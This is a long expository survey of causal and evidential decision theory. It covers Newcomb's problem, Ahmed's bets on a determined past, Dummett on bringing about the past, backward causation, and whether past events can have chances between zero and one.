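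Evidential decision theory, the view that acts should be judged by how good the news of performing them would be, uses a simpler formula. Armendt traces it to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory of rational decision:

evidential value of A = the sum, over every O, of C(O | A) × (value of O)

This is the same as weighting each K by C(K | A), her credence in K given that she performs the act, instead of by C(K). The two theories therefore differ only when an act is evidence about something it doesn't influence.

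Stalnaker's smoking gene is an example. Suppose the numbers are the same as earlier, and that a person values smoking at 5 points and cancer at −100.

| Theory and act | Credence in the gene | Credence in cancer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, smoke | 0.2 | 0.14 | −9 |
| Causal, don't smoke | 0.2 | 0.14 | −14 |
| Evidential, smoke | 0.6 | 0.32 | −27 |
| Evidential, don't smoke | 0.1 | 0.095 | −9.5 |

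In this imaginary case smoking is harmless, so she loses 5 points by refusing to smoke, without protecting herself from anything. Most people side with the causal theory here. Defenders of the evidential theory often reply that the gene works by causing a desire to smoke. If she has already noticed that desire, she learns nothing more about her genes by smoking, and the evidential formula also gives smoking the higher value.

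Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a version of this case to separate the objective and subjective parts of the two theories. One can compare how well off smokers and non-smokers are on average, or how well off people would be on average if everyone smoked and if nobody did. Both comparisons are about the population, but a person deciding whether to smoke has only her own estimates of these averages. Sjölander therefore gives each agent a separate subjective model and defines both decision theories in terms of it. An agent can follow either theory perfectly and still do badly if her model is wrong.

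### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the theories conflict is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. She is 99% confident that he was right, whichever she chooses.

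| Act | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we measure value in dollars, the evidential values are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let c be her present credence that the opaque box is full. Then

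one box: c × 1,000,000

both boxes: c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever c is, so she doesn't need to work out how likely the box is to be full.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for the theories to disagree. If he is right with probability r, taking one box has the higher evidential value when (2r − 1) × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, or when r is above 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could therefore build a real Newcomb problem with present technology. A predictor could beat chance from ordinary statistical patterns, perhaps in people's ages or course grades. Neal requires that nothing a participant knows about herself changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, which rules out the reply about noticing one's own desires. He thinks it is clear that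 she should take both boxes in such realistic cases. Leaving $1,000 behind won't change her grades or what the predictor concluded from them.

Neal reaches a different answer for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and that, on some theories of mind, the simulation would be conscious. A participant then couldn't tell whether she was real or simulated. If she is the simulation, the contents of the box are not yet settled, and her choice influences them. Suppose she is only 1% confident that she is the simulation, and she wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box gains an expected 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and gives up an expected 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. Causal decision theory therefore also favours taking one box.

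### "The money is already there or it isn't"

The usual argument for taking both boxes compares the columns of the table. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and her choice doesn't affect which. If it is full, taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Since she is $1,000 better off either way, she should take both.

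Kment adds a version that goes back to Nozick. If the chooser found out what was in the opaque box, she would want to take both boxes, whatever was in it. She knows this in advance, so it seems she should do now what she would do if she were better informed.

An evidential decision theorist can agree that the contents are settled and still take one box. A settled fact can be unknown, and her own act can be evidence about it, just as a car's failure to start is evidence of frost. Given that she takes one box, her credence that it is full should be 99%. She would take both if she saw the contents, but only because her act would then give her no further evidence about them.

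Evidential decision theorists also point out that about 990 out of 1,000 people who take one box become millionaires, compared with about 10 out of 1,000 who take both. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that people who take both boxes tend to leave poor, but causal decision theorists regard this as irrelevant because most of those people faced an empty box and would have left with even less if they had taken only that box.

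Sjölander complains that philosophers on both sides claim their theory "gets the case right" without defining success, and proposes judging a decision theory by imagining it enforced across a whole population, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when people are taught to take one box. Teaching them before the predictor examines them could lead him to fill more boxes, while teaching them afterwards could only cost them $1,000 each. So a person can be glad that she was brought up to take one box and still have $1,000 to gain by taking both.

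The argument for taking both boxes needs more than the zero-or-one rule. The rule implies that the chance that the box is full is now either one or zero, and the two columns represent these cases. An evidential decision theorist can accept this too. The argument also needs the premise that her choice does not influence which column she is in. In Haddawy's logic, the zero-or-one rule guarantees this premise, but only because of how he defines influence.

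With that premise, the argument no longer needs the zero-or-one rule. Suppose the predictor tossed a biased coin to decide whether to fill the box and, as Hoefer would say, the chance that it is full is still 0.3. Taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. The same is true if a machine will randomly either fill the box or leave it empty tomorrow and she can't affect the machine, even though the contents are not settled yet.

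Kment uses an example from Dorothy Edgington to show that we reason this way about the future. You decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then comes up in a random draw. It seems right to say that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, even though the draw came after your decision. But it seems wrong to say that 17 would still have come up if the company had used a different machine. We hold the result fixed in the first case because buying a ticket doesn't influence the draw, and let it vary in the second because the choice of machine does.

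Some people who favour one box reject the premise instead. The blog post *Can you control the past?* argues that we can "control" events we have no causal contact with, including past ones. Its main example is a pair of identical deterministic programs with the same inputs. Whatever one writes on a whiteboard, the other writes too, even if they are light years apart. A causal decision theorist can agree that each program's choice is perfect evidence of the other's. The two sides disagree about whether that dependence gives someone a reason to act.

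### Praying for someone whose ship has already sunk

"It is already settled, so nothing I do matters" is a much worse argument than the one for taking both boxes. The contents of the opaque box are settled, but the choice still makes a difference of $1,000. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, asks whether the first argument works even when the settled fact is what a person wants to affect.

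In Dummett's example, a father hears on the radio that a ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. His son was on board, so he prays that his son was among them. Dummett had been told that orthodox Jewish theologians regard such a prayer as blasphemous, because it asks God to change the past, which is logically impossible. Dummett replies that the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning that has already happened. If God knew in advance that the father would pray, God could have answered the prayer two hours before he said it.

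The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) makes the same distinction between changing the past and influencing it. Nobody can make the past different from what it was, just as nobody can make the future different from what it will be. Influencing the past would only mean helping to make it what it was.

Someone might still tell the father that his prayer is pointless. Dummett compares this objection with an argument popular in London during the bombing.

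| Step | The air raid | The shipwreck |
|---|---|---|
| Either | You will be killed in this raid, or you won't | Your son has drowned, or he hasn't |
| In the first case | Precautions will fail | The prayer will fail |
| In the second case | Precautions are unnecessary | The prayer is unnecessary |
| Therefore | Taking precautions is pointless | Praying is pointless |

The left-hand argument is fatalism, and almost everyone rejects it. You may survive the raid because you go to the shelter, so the fact that you will survive doesn't show that you would survive if you stayed at home.

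Dummett traces the mistake to the word "if", which can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, "if you take no precautions, you will survive" follows from the fact that you will survive. But a statement read this way is also true whenever its "if" part is false, so if you do take precautions, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" is true as well. The first statement is therefore no reason to think that the precautions don't work. On a stronger reading, the first statement is about what would happen if you took no precautions, and it doesn't follow from the fact that you will survive.

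The same reply works for the shipwreck. Showing that the prayer is pointless requires the premise that the son's survival doesn't depend on it. That premise is very plausible for a shipwreck two hours ago, but the corresponding premise about an air raid in ten minutes is false.

The shipwreck's being settled doesn't establish this premise. If determinism is true, whether you will survive tonight's raid is also settled, and your chance of surviving is already one or zero. Going to the shelter can still save your life, because it is part of how the past leads to your survival. The cases differ because taking shelter influences whether you survive a raid, while praying after a shipwreck, as far as we know, has no influence on who survived it.

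Dummett then asks why we are so sure that acts can't influence the past. He imagines a tribe that sends its young men away to hunt lions. They spend two days travelling, two hunting and two returning, and their chief dances for all six days to make them brave. We tell the chief that the last two days of dancing are useless because the hunt is over. He replies that one chief used to stop after four days, with disastrous results. He says he also fell ill twice after four days of dancing, and the young men turned out to have been cowards both times.

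We can challenge the chief to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances and the report is true, dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he tries to dance and finds that he can't, the young men's bravery seems to make the dance possible, rather than the dance making them brave. But Dummett points out that the chief might usually manage to dance, and that it might then often emerge that someone had bribed the observers to lie. After enough such cases, the chief could reasonably treat his dancing as evidence against a report of cowardice.

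He would then have to give up one of three beliefs:

- His dancing is correlated with the young men's earlier bravery.
- He can dance or not, as he chooses.
- He can find out whether they were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

We rarely hold all three beliefs about a future event, because what we expect to happen often depends on what we intend to do. We take the third for granted about past events. Dummett thinks this is why bringing about the past seems impossible. He also thinks that if our experience were different, someone could reasonably keep the first two beliefs and give up the third.

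The philosopher Max Black had used a similar challenge, known as the bilking argument, against backward causation in 1956. If a later event supposedly causes an earlier one, we can wait for the earlier event and then try to prevent the later one. *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past* (2020) finds two sceptical arguments in Dummett's paper, and accepts his reply to the first but not to the second.

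We can apply the chief's test to Newcomb's problem by letting people look inside the opaque box before they choose. If the predictor has only studied their habits, someone who finds the box empty can still take it alone, and someone who finds it full can take both. The correlation between choice and contents no longer holds once people know the contents, which is a reason to think the choice never caused them. Before his experiment, the chief reasoned as an evidential decision theorist would, because he thought dancing was worthwhile on the grounds that it made earlier bravery more probable.

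### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, presents a hard case for causal decision theory, which relies on a fixed past. A woman must either raise her arm or keep it down, and either act counts as a bet on P. In Kment's version, P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together make it certain that she will keep her arm down.

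| Act | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She is certain that determinism is true, so she knows that P is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it. She is therefore sure to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she keeps it down. Ahmed concludes that she should obviously keep it down, and the evidential formula gives the same answer.

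The causal calculation comes out the other way. P is about yesterday and the laws, and she can't influence either. If p is her credence in P, the causal values are

raise: p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1

keep down: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

Raising her arm is worth $9 more than the alternative, whatever p is. If p is 0.9, raising it is worth $8.90, almost all of it from a $10 prize she knows she won't win.

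The same reasoning favoured taking both boxes. In both cases, one act does better in each column, and the person can't influence which column she is in. A causal decision theorist who thinks the woman should keep her arm down has to explain why the reasoning fails here but not in Newcomb's problem.

One difference is that determinism settles her act as well as P. If P is true, the chance that she will raise her arm is already zero. Step 3 of the causal procedure requires the chance of each outcome if she does raise it, and calculating this as a ratio of chances means dividing by zero. Skyrms's formula has the same problem, because she has zero credence that P is true and she raises her arm. Versions based on what would happen if she raised her arm do give an answer, but they need a theory of what would have been different.

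### Does she really have a choice?

Some causal decision theorists refuse to apply their theory to Ahmed's case. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that a person in such a situation can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. But if determinism is true, only one act is ever compatible with the past and the laws, so his argument would apply to every decision. James Joyce avoids this result by making the problem depend on how we describe the decision. Someone choosing whether to take an umbrella can consider just rain and no rain, and neither settles what she will do. In Ahmed's case, the payoffs depend on whether the past determines the agent's act, so she can't ignore whether it does.

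Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case where the past rules out only one of three acts. The person doesn't know which of three states is actual. The first rules out act 1, the second rules out act 2 and the third rules out act 3.

| Act | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $100 (ruled out) | $0 | $0 |
| Act 2 | $10 | $0 (ruled out) | $10 |
| Act 3 | $10 | $10 | $0 (ruled out) |

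If she thinks the three states equally likely, the usual causal calculation gives act 1 a value of about $33 and acts 2 and 3 about $7 each. But act 1 can never pay anything, while acts 2 and 3 are each certain to pay $10. A causal decision theorist can't dismiss this example by saying that there is no decision to make, because every state leaves two acts open.

Toby Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) argues that the difficulty arises whenever a person thinks her choice might be predetermined. She then has to consider impossible combinations of acts and states, which have no sensible value. But the reasoning that supports taking both boxes gives some of these combinations a probability above zero, so the whole sum is undefined. She could assume that her choices are never predetermined, whatever her evidence. She could also give up the argument for always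 taking both boxes, or allow impossible outcomes to count, which leads back to Ahmed's problem. Solomon thinks each option has a serious drawback.

### Ignoring outcomes that the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson propose removing impossible combinations of act and state before doing the causal calculation. For each act, the person ignores any state in which performing it would break the laws of nature, and rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to one. In Ahmed's case, raising her arm is then worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. In ordinary cases there are no such states to remove, so the result doesn't change.

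This theory is called causal because the agent excludes an outcome when the laws of nature forbid it, not because her act would be a sign of something bad. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes when the predictor expected one is unlikely, but the laws allow it, so she keeps that outcome in her calculation.

What she should do is less clear if she is only 99% certain that the laws forbid an outcome. She could exclude only outcomes she is certain are impossible, or any outcome whose impossibility she is confident of beyond some threshold, but then a tiny change in confidence could reverse her decision. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to an answer. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that their theory handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it will always favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

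Kment accepts that it won't always be right to take both. On his view, a person should hold fixed everything that she is certain her decision doesn't affect, including the connections between facts. The woman in Ahmed's case is certain that the past and the laws connect P with keeping her arm down, so she shouldn't consider raising it and winning $10. In the cases Kment considers, this leads to a mixture of the two theories:

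value of A = q × (evidential value if determined) + (1 − q) × (causal value if not determined)

Here "determined" means that facts unaffected by her decision already settle whether she performs A. Her credence that her choice is determined in this sense, on the assumption that those facts are compatible with A, is q.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule favours one box if she is certain that such facts determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't. When she is uncertain, it often favours one box. Suppose she thinks herself equally likely to make either choice, and that the predictor is 99% reliable whether or not her choice is determined. Taking one box is better by $979,000 if her choice is determined, and taking both is better by $1,000 if it isn't. The rule then favours one box if her credence in determination is above about 0.2%. Few people could rule out determinism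 with that much confidence, so in practice Kment's rule conflicts with most of what causal decision theorists wanted to say about Newcomb's problem.

### Is keeping her arm down really the right answer?

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that people find Ahmed's example persuasive partly because of how the bet is settled. If the bookmaker settles it by watching the woman's arm, her payoff depends on what she does, which she controls. Causal decision theory then also implies that she should keep her arm down.

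The wording of P matters too. Schwarz compares it with a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which sounds impossible to lose. But if she had bet the other way, at least her bet would have been different, so she would seem to win by betting against a truism. The phrase "the actual laws" in P can cause a similar confusion. On one natural reading, P means little more than that she will keep her arm down, and she can make that false by raising it.

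Schwarz removes these complications by supposing that a person simply prefers the world to have been in a certain state 10,000 years ago, one that would determine that she will lower her hand. She also enjoys raising her hand. He thinks this is just like Newcomb's problem. She can't do anything about the ancient state, so she might as well raise her hand. Someone who shares this intuition doesn't need to change causal decision theory to deal with bets on the past.

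Schwarz is more troubled by another of Ahmed's examples, in which a person wants to say something true and must either affirm or deny a deterministic theory that she has good reason to believe. Surely she should affirm it. But suppose that the theory is true and she affirms it. The theory and the past together guarantee that she does so. If she had denied the theory and the past had been the same, the theory would therefore have been false, and her denial would also have been true. By this reasoning, denying the theory always does at least as well as affirming it.

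The reasoning assumes that if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same and the laws would have been different. Cian Dorr argues that the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different, which gives the right answer here. But Kment replies that the problem returns with another bet. The payoffs are the same as in Ahmed's table, but P is now the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, would lead from yesterday's actual state to a lowered arm. If we hold the laws fixed, the causal calculation again favours raising her arm.

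*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also by Williamson and Sandgren, considers letting her reason about impossible worlds, where she acts differently but the past and the laws are the same. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) argues that giving up either the fixed past or the fixed laws causes problems for causal decision theory, and develops an account of "what would have happened" that is meant to do neither.

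Adam Elga turns the two kinds of case into a dilemma in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. He argues that no theory that judges acts by supposing that one performs them can recommend both affirming well-supported deterministic laws and always taking both boxes. Melissa Fusco replied in 2024 that the laws can be treated as predictors, and that a person's credences about settled facts change as they decide. Elga's proof assumes that the person evaluates both acts using the same starting credences, and Fusco tries to avoid his conclusion by rejecting that assumption.

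Sandgren and Williamson describe a case where such changes matter. Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past, and she knows that its truth would determine that she refuses a certain bet. If she accepts the bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. With her initial credence, the causal value of accepting is $9,899.90. But as she becomes inclined to accept, she gets evidence that the proposition is false, and once her credence in it falls below about 0.1%, refusing looks better. As she becomes inclined to refuse, she gets evidence that the proposition is true, and it becomes probable again. On one of Joyce's proposals, she should keep adjusting her credences until she is indifferent between the two acts. Sandgren and Williamson object that she should not even be indifferent, because if she accepts, she is certain to lose $10.

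## Cases in which the past may keep a chance between zero and one

Ahmed's cases are difficult for causal decision theory because nobody can influence yesterday's state of the universe. If someone could, the zero-or-one rule would be in doubt, because Eagle's arguments for it assume that causes never come after their effects.

### A coin tossed into the distant past

Eagle imagines tossing a fair coin while stepping into a time machine, so that the coin lands in the distant past. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026), from a journal issue on Lewis's work about time travel, points out that travel to the past requires backward causation. Otherwise the toss is ordinary, with equal chances of heads and tails. But the coin landed long before anyone tossed it, so under the zero-or-one rule its chance of heads is already zero or one while it is still in the thrower's hand.

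Eagle defends the rule but accepts that it fails here. He holds that the chance of an outcome depends on whatever has already influenced that outcome. For this coin, those influences are its shape and the way someone throws it. The result is one of their effects, even though it occurs earlier, so we should let it vary when we ask what the coin can do.

He also has the coin land so far in the past that the result has no bearing on the probabilities of present events. If the coin had instead landed in the thrower's living room last year, she might have found it there, and remembering the result might affect how she throws the coin now. The result would then be a cause of the toss as well as an effect.

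Eagle doesn't think this exception matters much, because he never claimed that the rule was a necessary truth. He thinks present evidence makes it reasonable to conclude that nobody travels in time and that no causes come after their effects. If so, the rule is true of actual chances. It fails in the imaginary case for the reason his theory predicts.

### Tying chance to causal history

Cusbert (2018), in *Backwards Causation and the Chancy Past*, argues for replacing the rule instead of allowing exceptions to it. Chances are usually taken to be relative to times, and only future events can be chancy. Cusbert makes chances relative to causal histories instead, and only events causally downstream of a history can be chancy. If a chancy future event has effects in the past, those effects can be chancy too. Cusbert (2013), in *The arrow of chance*, illustrated this with the imaginary "ORACLE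 experiments" of a Professor Retrograde.

Backward causation poses a problem for the usual view. Suppose a device lets the toss of a fair coin on Tuesday cause a lamp in a sealed box to shine on Monday, green if the coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. The device never fails, and it is now Monday night.

The lamp shone on Monday, so on the usual view the chance that it was green is now one or zero. But it was green if and only if Tuesday's coin toss will land heads, so the two must have the same chance. The chance of heads is therefore also one or zero, even though the coin is fair, the toss is still in the future, and nothing that could influence it has settled the result. Anyone who gives heads a chance of 1/2 must also give Monday's lamp a 1/2 chance of having been green.

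The causal view allows this. Relative to everything that has influenced the toss so far, heads and green each have a chance of 1/2. If someone opens the box on Monday night and sees green, the causal history of what she sees includes the lamp and the toss that lit it. Relative to that history, heads and green both have a chance of one. Cusbert concludes that the past can be chancy but the causal history can't.

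In ordinary cases, where causes come before their effects, the causal view gives the results that made the usual view attractive. It resembles Belnap's method for calculating chances in relativity, which also replaced "before t" with "in the causal past of e".

A defender of the usual view could accept that Tuesday's toss isn't chancy. Meacham took this view of a case with an infallible crystal ball, whose prediction makes the chance of heads one in advance. But then two identical coins, tossed in the same way, would have different chances of heads just because one controls a lamp. Cusbert, in *How Stable Is Objective Chance?*, defends the principle that exact duplicates of a physical set-up must yield the same chances if they have the same chances of being subject to the same outside influences. This seems to rule out such a difference. The lamp doesn't influence the coin, so the chance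 of heads should be the usual 1/2.

One could also deny that the device is possible. In *No Crystal Balls*, Spencer (2018) argues that there couldn't be any crystal balls, meaning present things that carry information about an undetermined future, as the lamp would. Spencer wants to defend the simple principle that a person's credences should match their expectation of the present chances. Someone who has seen the green light should be certain of heads, which would violate the principle if the present chance of heads were still 1/2. Cusbert could reply that the chance is one relative to the observer's causal history, but the principle would then need to specify whose causal history is relevant.

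### Causal loops

In *Loops and the Geometry of Chance*, Jäger (2025) objects that Cusbert's view also makes too many chances trivial. He imagines a pharmacist who follows an evil sibling back in time to save their infant grandfather from poison. The pharmacist has two doses of an antidote, each of which normally works half the time. The first fails and the second works. What chance did the first dose have of working when the pharmacist gave it?

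The first dose's failure led to the second dose, the grandfather's survival, the pharmacist's birth and the journey back in time. The failure is therefore part of the causal history of the pharmacist giving the first dose, so on the causal view that dose had no chance of working.

Jäger's answer is 2/3, and a calculation gives the same number. Normally there is a 1/2 chance that the first dose works, a 1/4 chance that only the second does, and a 1/4 chance that both fail. If both fail, the grandfather dies and the pharmacist is never born to treat him, so we can drop that case. The chance that the first dose works is then (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

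Jäger's main argument uses a simpler world in which time is a circle, 100 billion years round. A single particle is red, green or blue, and changes colour at the end of about two days in ten. Each day's colour causes the next day's around the circle, so every colour the particle ever has is part of every day's causal history. On both the usual view and Cusbert's, every chance in this world is therefore zero or one. Jäger objects that it is natural and informative to describe the particle's behaviour with chances between zero and one. He adds that our own universe might have circular time for all we know, and that discovering this wouldn't show that radioactive decay isn't random.

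He therefore starts from "urchance", a function supplied by the fundamental laws that gives the probability of one proposition given another. Lewis's chances are urchances given the whole of history so far. But less information, such as the particle's colour today, is often enough to give a definite probability for what follows. Jäger regards these probabilities as objective chances too, because they follow from the laws alone.

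The drawback is that identical set-ups can have different chances, as the antidote does inside and outside the loop. Cusbert agrees that a set-up's chances depend on its place in a wider causal structure. Even if loops are too strange to matter, urchances given partial information exist without them. For example, the urchance that yesterday's coin landed heads, given only the state of the coin and its surroundings just before the toss, can still be 1/2 today.

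### Price on quantum mechanics

Backward causation may also occur in real cases. In some quantum experiments, physicists measure two particles from a common source that are now far apart. The results match in ways that seem to require an influence faster than light, which conflicts with special relativity.

The philosopher Huw Price proposed in 1994 that a particle's present properties depend partly on what will happen to it later. If two particles come from a common source, measuring one could then influence its earlier state, and through that the source, so nothing would have to travel faster than light between the places where the two are measured.

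As Eagle explains, this proposal implies that earlier states have physical chances given later ones. People rarely need these chances to set their credences, because the experimenters usually know the earlier state already. But if they know only the later state, and the earlier one was a chancy effect of it, their credence about the earlier state should match its chance given the later cause.

Eagle regards this as support for linking chance to causes, but it would still weaken his claim about the actual world. If Price is right, some past states in real laboratories have chances between zero and one, and the rule that past events have a chance of zero or one can be relied on only for events without later causes.

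Few philosophers think that backward causation actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, if causation can run both ways, we must give up the picture of the past generating the future, and with it the mathematical tractability of local theories. It also reports Evans's (2015) reply that nothing in the known structure of reality rules out backward causation. His argument assumes that the future is as real as the past and that the basic laws are symmetric in time. *The time-asymmetry of causation* calls for an account of why causes typically, but perhaps not necessarily, come before their effects.

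Kenneth Silver (2024), in *Backwards Causation in Social Institutions*, argues that backward causation is common in institutions, though not in physics. One might say, for example, that annulling a marriage on Friday makes it the case that the couple weren't married on Monday. This wouldn't threaten the zero-or-one rule if "they weren't married on Monday" is partly about Friday, just as "yesterday's ticket was the winning one" is partly about the later draw.

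### Working out the probability of a past state

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of heat, gases and melting ice in terms of enormous numbers of particles. It assigns past states probabilities between zero and one without backward causation.

A microstate is the exact position and velocity of every particle in a system. A macrostate is the system's large-scale condition, such as its temperature and pressure, and a vast number of microstates fit each macrostate. Phase space is the space of all possible microstates. Physicists use a standard measure, a generalised kind of volume, for the size of its regions.

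Suppose a half-melted ice cube is floating in a glass of warm water, and someone wants to know the probability that the cube was larger ten minutes ago.

1. Take all the microstates that fit the glass as it is now.
2. Trace each one back ten minutes. The laws of classical physics are deterministic, so each microstate has only one past.
3. Pick out the microstates in whose past the cube was larger.
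4. Divide their volume by the volume of all the microstates in step 1.

In symbols, if q describes the present, p describes the state in question and μ is the measure, then

probability of p relative to q = μ(p and q) / μ(q)

*A Modest Proposal About Chance* describes such a ratio as the probability that a system picked at random from one region of phase space is in another region or heading there. The same method gives the probability that a baseball will break a window. The formula works for any proposition p, whether p is about the past or the future.

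### Why the measure favours a high-entropy past

Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and high-entropy macrostates take up far more of phase space than low-entropy ones. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and we record only which half each one is in, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Only one has every molecule on the left, while about 96% have between 40 and 60 molecules on each side.

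For the same reason, nearly all the microstates that fit the glass as it is now lead to a smaller ice cube in ten minutes, which is the correct prediction. But the classical laws work equally well backwards in time. For every microstate there is another with the same particle positions and opposite velocities. The two look the same, and the second one's past looks like the first one's future in reverse. So in nearly all the microstates the cube was also smaller ten minutes ago, and the measure makes it almost certain that the ice formed by itself out of warmer water.

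The same reasoning makes a low-entropy beginning of the universe overwhelmingly improbable. Most physicists and philosophers don't accept this conclusion. The standard correction is to assume that the universe began in a tiny, low-entropy region of phase space, which the philosopher David Albert calls the past hypothesis. When we apply the four steps, we keep only the microstates that trace back to such a beginning.

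Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million equally large groups of microstates fit the glass as it is now. The cube was larger ten minutes ago in ten of them and smaller in the other 999,990, so the measure alone gives a larger cube a probability of 0.001%. Suppose also that nine of the ten trace back to a low-entropy beginning, but only one of the 999,990 does. If we count only the groups with that beginning, ten remain. The cube was larger in nine of them, so the probability rises to 90%. The real proportions are far more extreme. Eagle notes that there are also worries about how a fact about the whole universe can govern what happens in a single glass.

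### Are these probabilities chances?

Loewer (2001) and Meacham (2005) argued that statistical-mechanical probabilities are chances because, like other chances, they explain what happens and people reasonably rely on them when forming credences.

In Meacham's main example, we have partial information about a system at two times and want to know its state in between. Suppose someone records the size of an ice cube at noon and at two o'clock, and wants to know its size at one. The formula gives the possible sizes probabilities between zero and one, even though one o'clock is already past when she makes the second record. If she had made the second record at half past one instead, the formula could give different probabilities, also between zero and one. If these probabilities are chances, the rule that past events have a chance of zero or one is false.

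Eagle replies that these probabilities can't be chances because they change with further information about causes. Learning that someone stirred the water at half past twelve raises the probability that the cube was small at one o'clock. A chance, like an atom's chance of decaying, should already take the relevant causes into account. The probability given the two records doesn't, although it may be the best guide for someone who has only the records.

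He adds that some of these probabilities are conditional chances from an earlier time. The number for one o'clock may be the chance, at noon, of a certain size at one given the size at two, much like the 2/3 in the three-coin example. But this won't always work, because the chance at noon depends on more facts about noon than her record contains.

Eagle's test may exclude too much. In a deterministic world, the exact present microstate contains all the causes of tomorrow's events, so including it would make every probability about tomorrow one or zero. Statistical mechanics would then give no future event a chance between zero and one either. Eagle avoids this result by allowing conversations in which we don't hold the deterministic laws fixed. Someone who agrees with Meacham could then ask why there is no conversation in which we hold only the two records fixed. Eagle answers that "chance"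 always refers to a function that includes the relevant causal information, but that is the point in dispute.

Eagle says there is little reason to think that classical statistical mechanics involves backward causation. Albert disagrees, arguing that in certain situations we can cause events in our own past. In *Backward Causation: Harder Than It Looks*, Stradis (2022) says that Albert's view appears to make such cases extremely common, but proposes a way to block this consequence. If even a few of these cases are real, then by Eagle's standard some past states may have a chance between zero and one.

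The beginning of the universe raises another problem for Lewis's view. It was never in the future, so on his view it could never have had a chance between zero and one. Yet people who accept the past hypothesis often reason that a low-entropy beginning would have been extremely improbable without it, and that a theory without it is therefore probably wrong. We reason the same way when a supposedly fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, and this reasoning seems to require chances. Meacham argues that the probabilities aren't just credences based on treating all the possibilities alike, and Eagle finds this persuasive.

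Eagle therefore accepts that the universe's beginning can have a chance between zero and one. It has no earlier causes, so when we try to explain it, we can hold only the laws fixed. "Chance" then refers to the function that the laws supply before we add any history, and such chances belong to no particular time. Unlike the time machine case, this exception concerns the actual world. Eagle limits it to explanation, because predictions should take into account what has already happened. Those who think the low-entropy beginning needs no explanation, like the philosopher Craig Callender, have less need for the exception.

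### Chances that don't change once the result is in

Hoefer thinks chances in general are not tied to particular times. In his theory, a chance belongs to a kind of set-up, such as tossing a fair coin by hand, and particular tosses have that chance because they are instances of the kind. The overall pattern of actual events determines the chance's value.

That pattern includes how often such tosses land heads, but the chance need not equal the frequency, because symmetry and simplicity also count. If 50.02% of all the fair coins ever tossed had landed heads, the chance could still be exactly 1/2. A set-up that occurs only once, or never, can also have a chance.

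Hoefer says that yesterday's coin toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads, even though it landed tails, because it will always be an instance of the same kind of toss. The order of events within the process still matters, since the outcome typically comes after the starting conditions, but it doesn't matter whether the whole process is in our past or future.

Hoefer also wants chances to exist whatever the fundamental laws turn out to be. On Lewis's later theory, they exist only if the best overall system of laws includes probabilities, and we don't know that it does. Hoefer calls this "disastrous", because he thinks chances plainly exist in lotteries and card games, and possibly in how often he catches the 9:37 train to work.

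Eagle objects that using one chance function for all times breaks the links between chance, causation, ability and prediction. Hoefer can answer, as with the labyrinth, that each stage of a process is a separate set-up with its own unchanging chance.

But a single event can belong to several kinds of set-up with different chances. Yesterday's toss was a toss of a fair coin, and also a toss from a certain height at a certain speed and angle. A machine that repeated those conditions closely enough might get tails nearly every time. To say that the chance of heads is 1/2, Hoefer must choose the broader kind. Lewis doesn't face this choice, because he always uses the complete history.

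The views of Lewis, Cusbert and Hoefer give different chances of heads for yesterday's coin, which landed tails, and for a coin that someone is about to toss into the distant past.

| What the chance is relative to | Yesterday's coin | The time-machine coin, just before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole of history so far (Lewis) | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Causal history so far (Cusbert) | 0 | 1/2 |
| The kind of set-up (Hoefer) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

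### If the laws and the past fix everything

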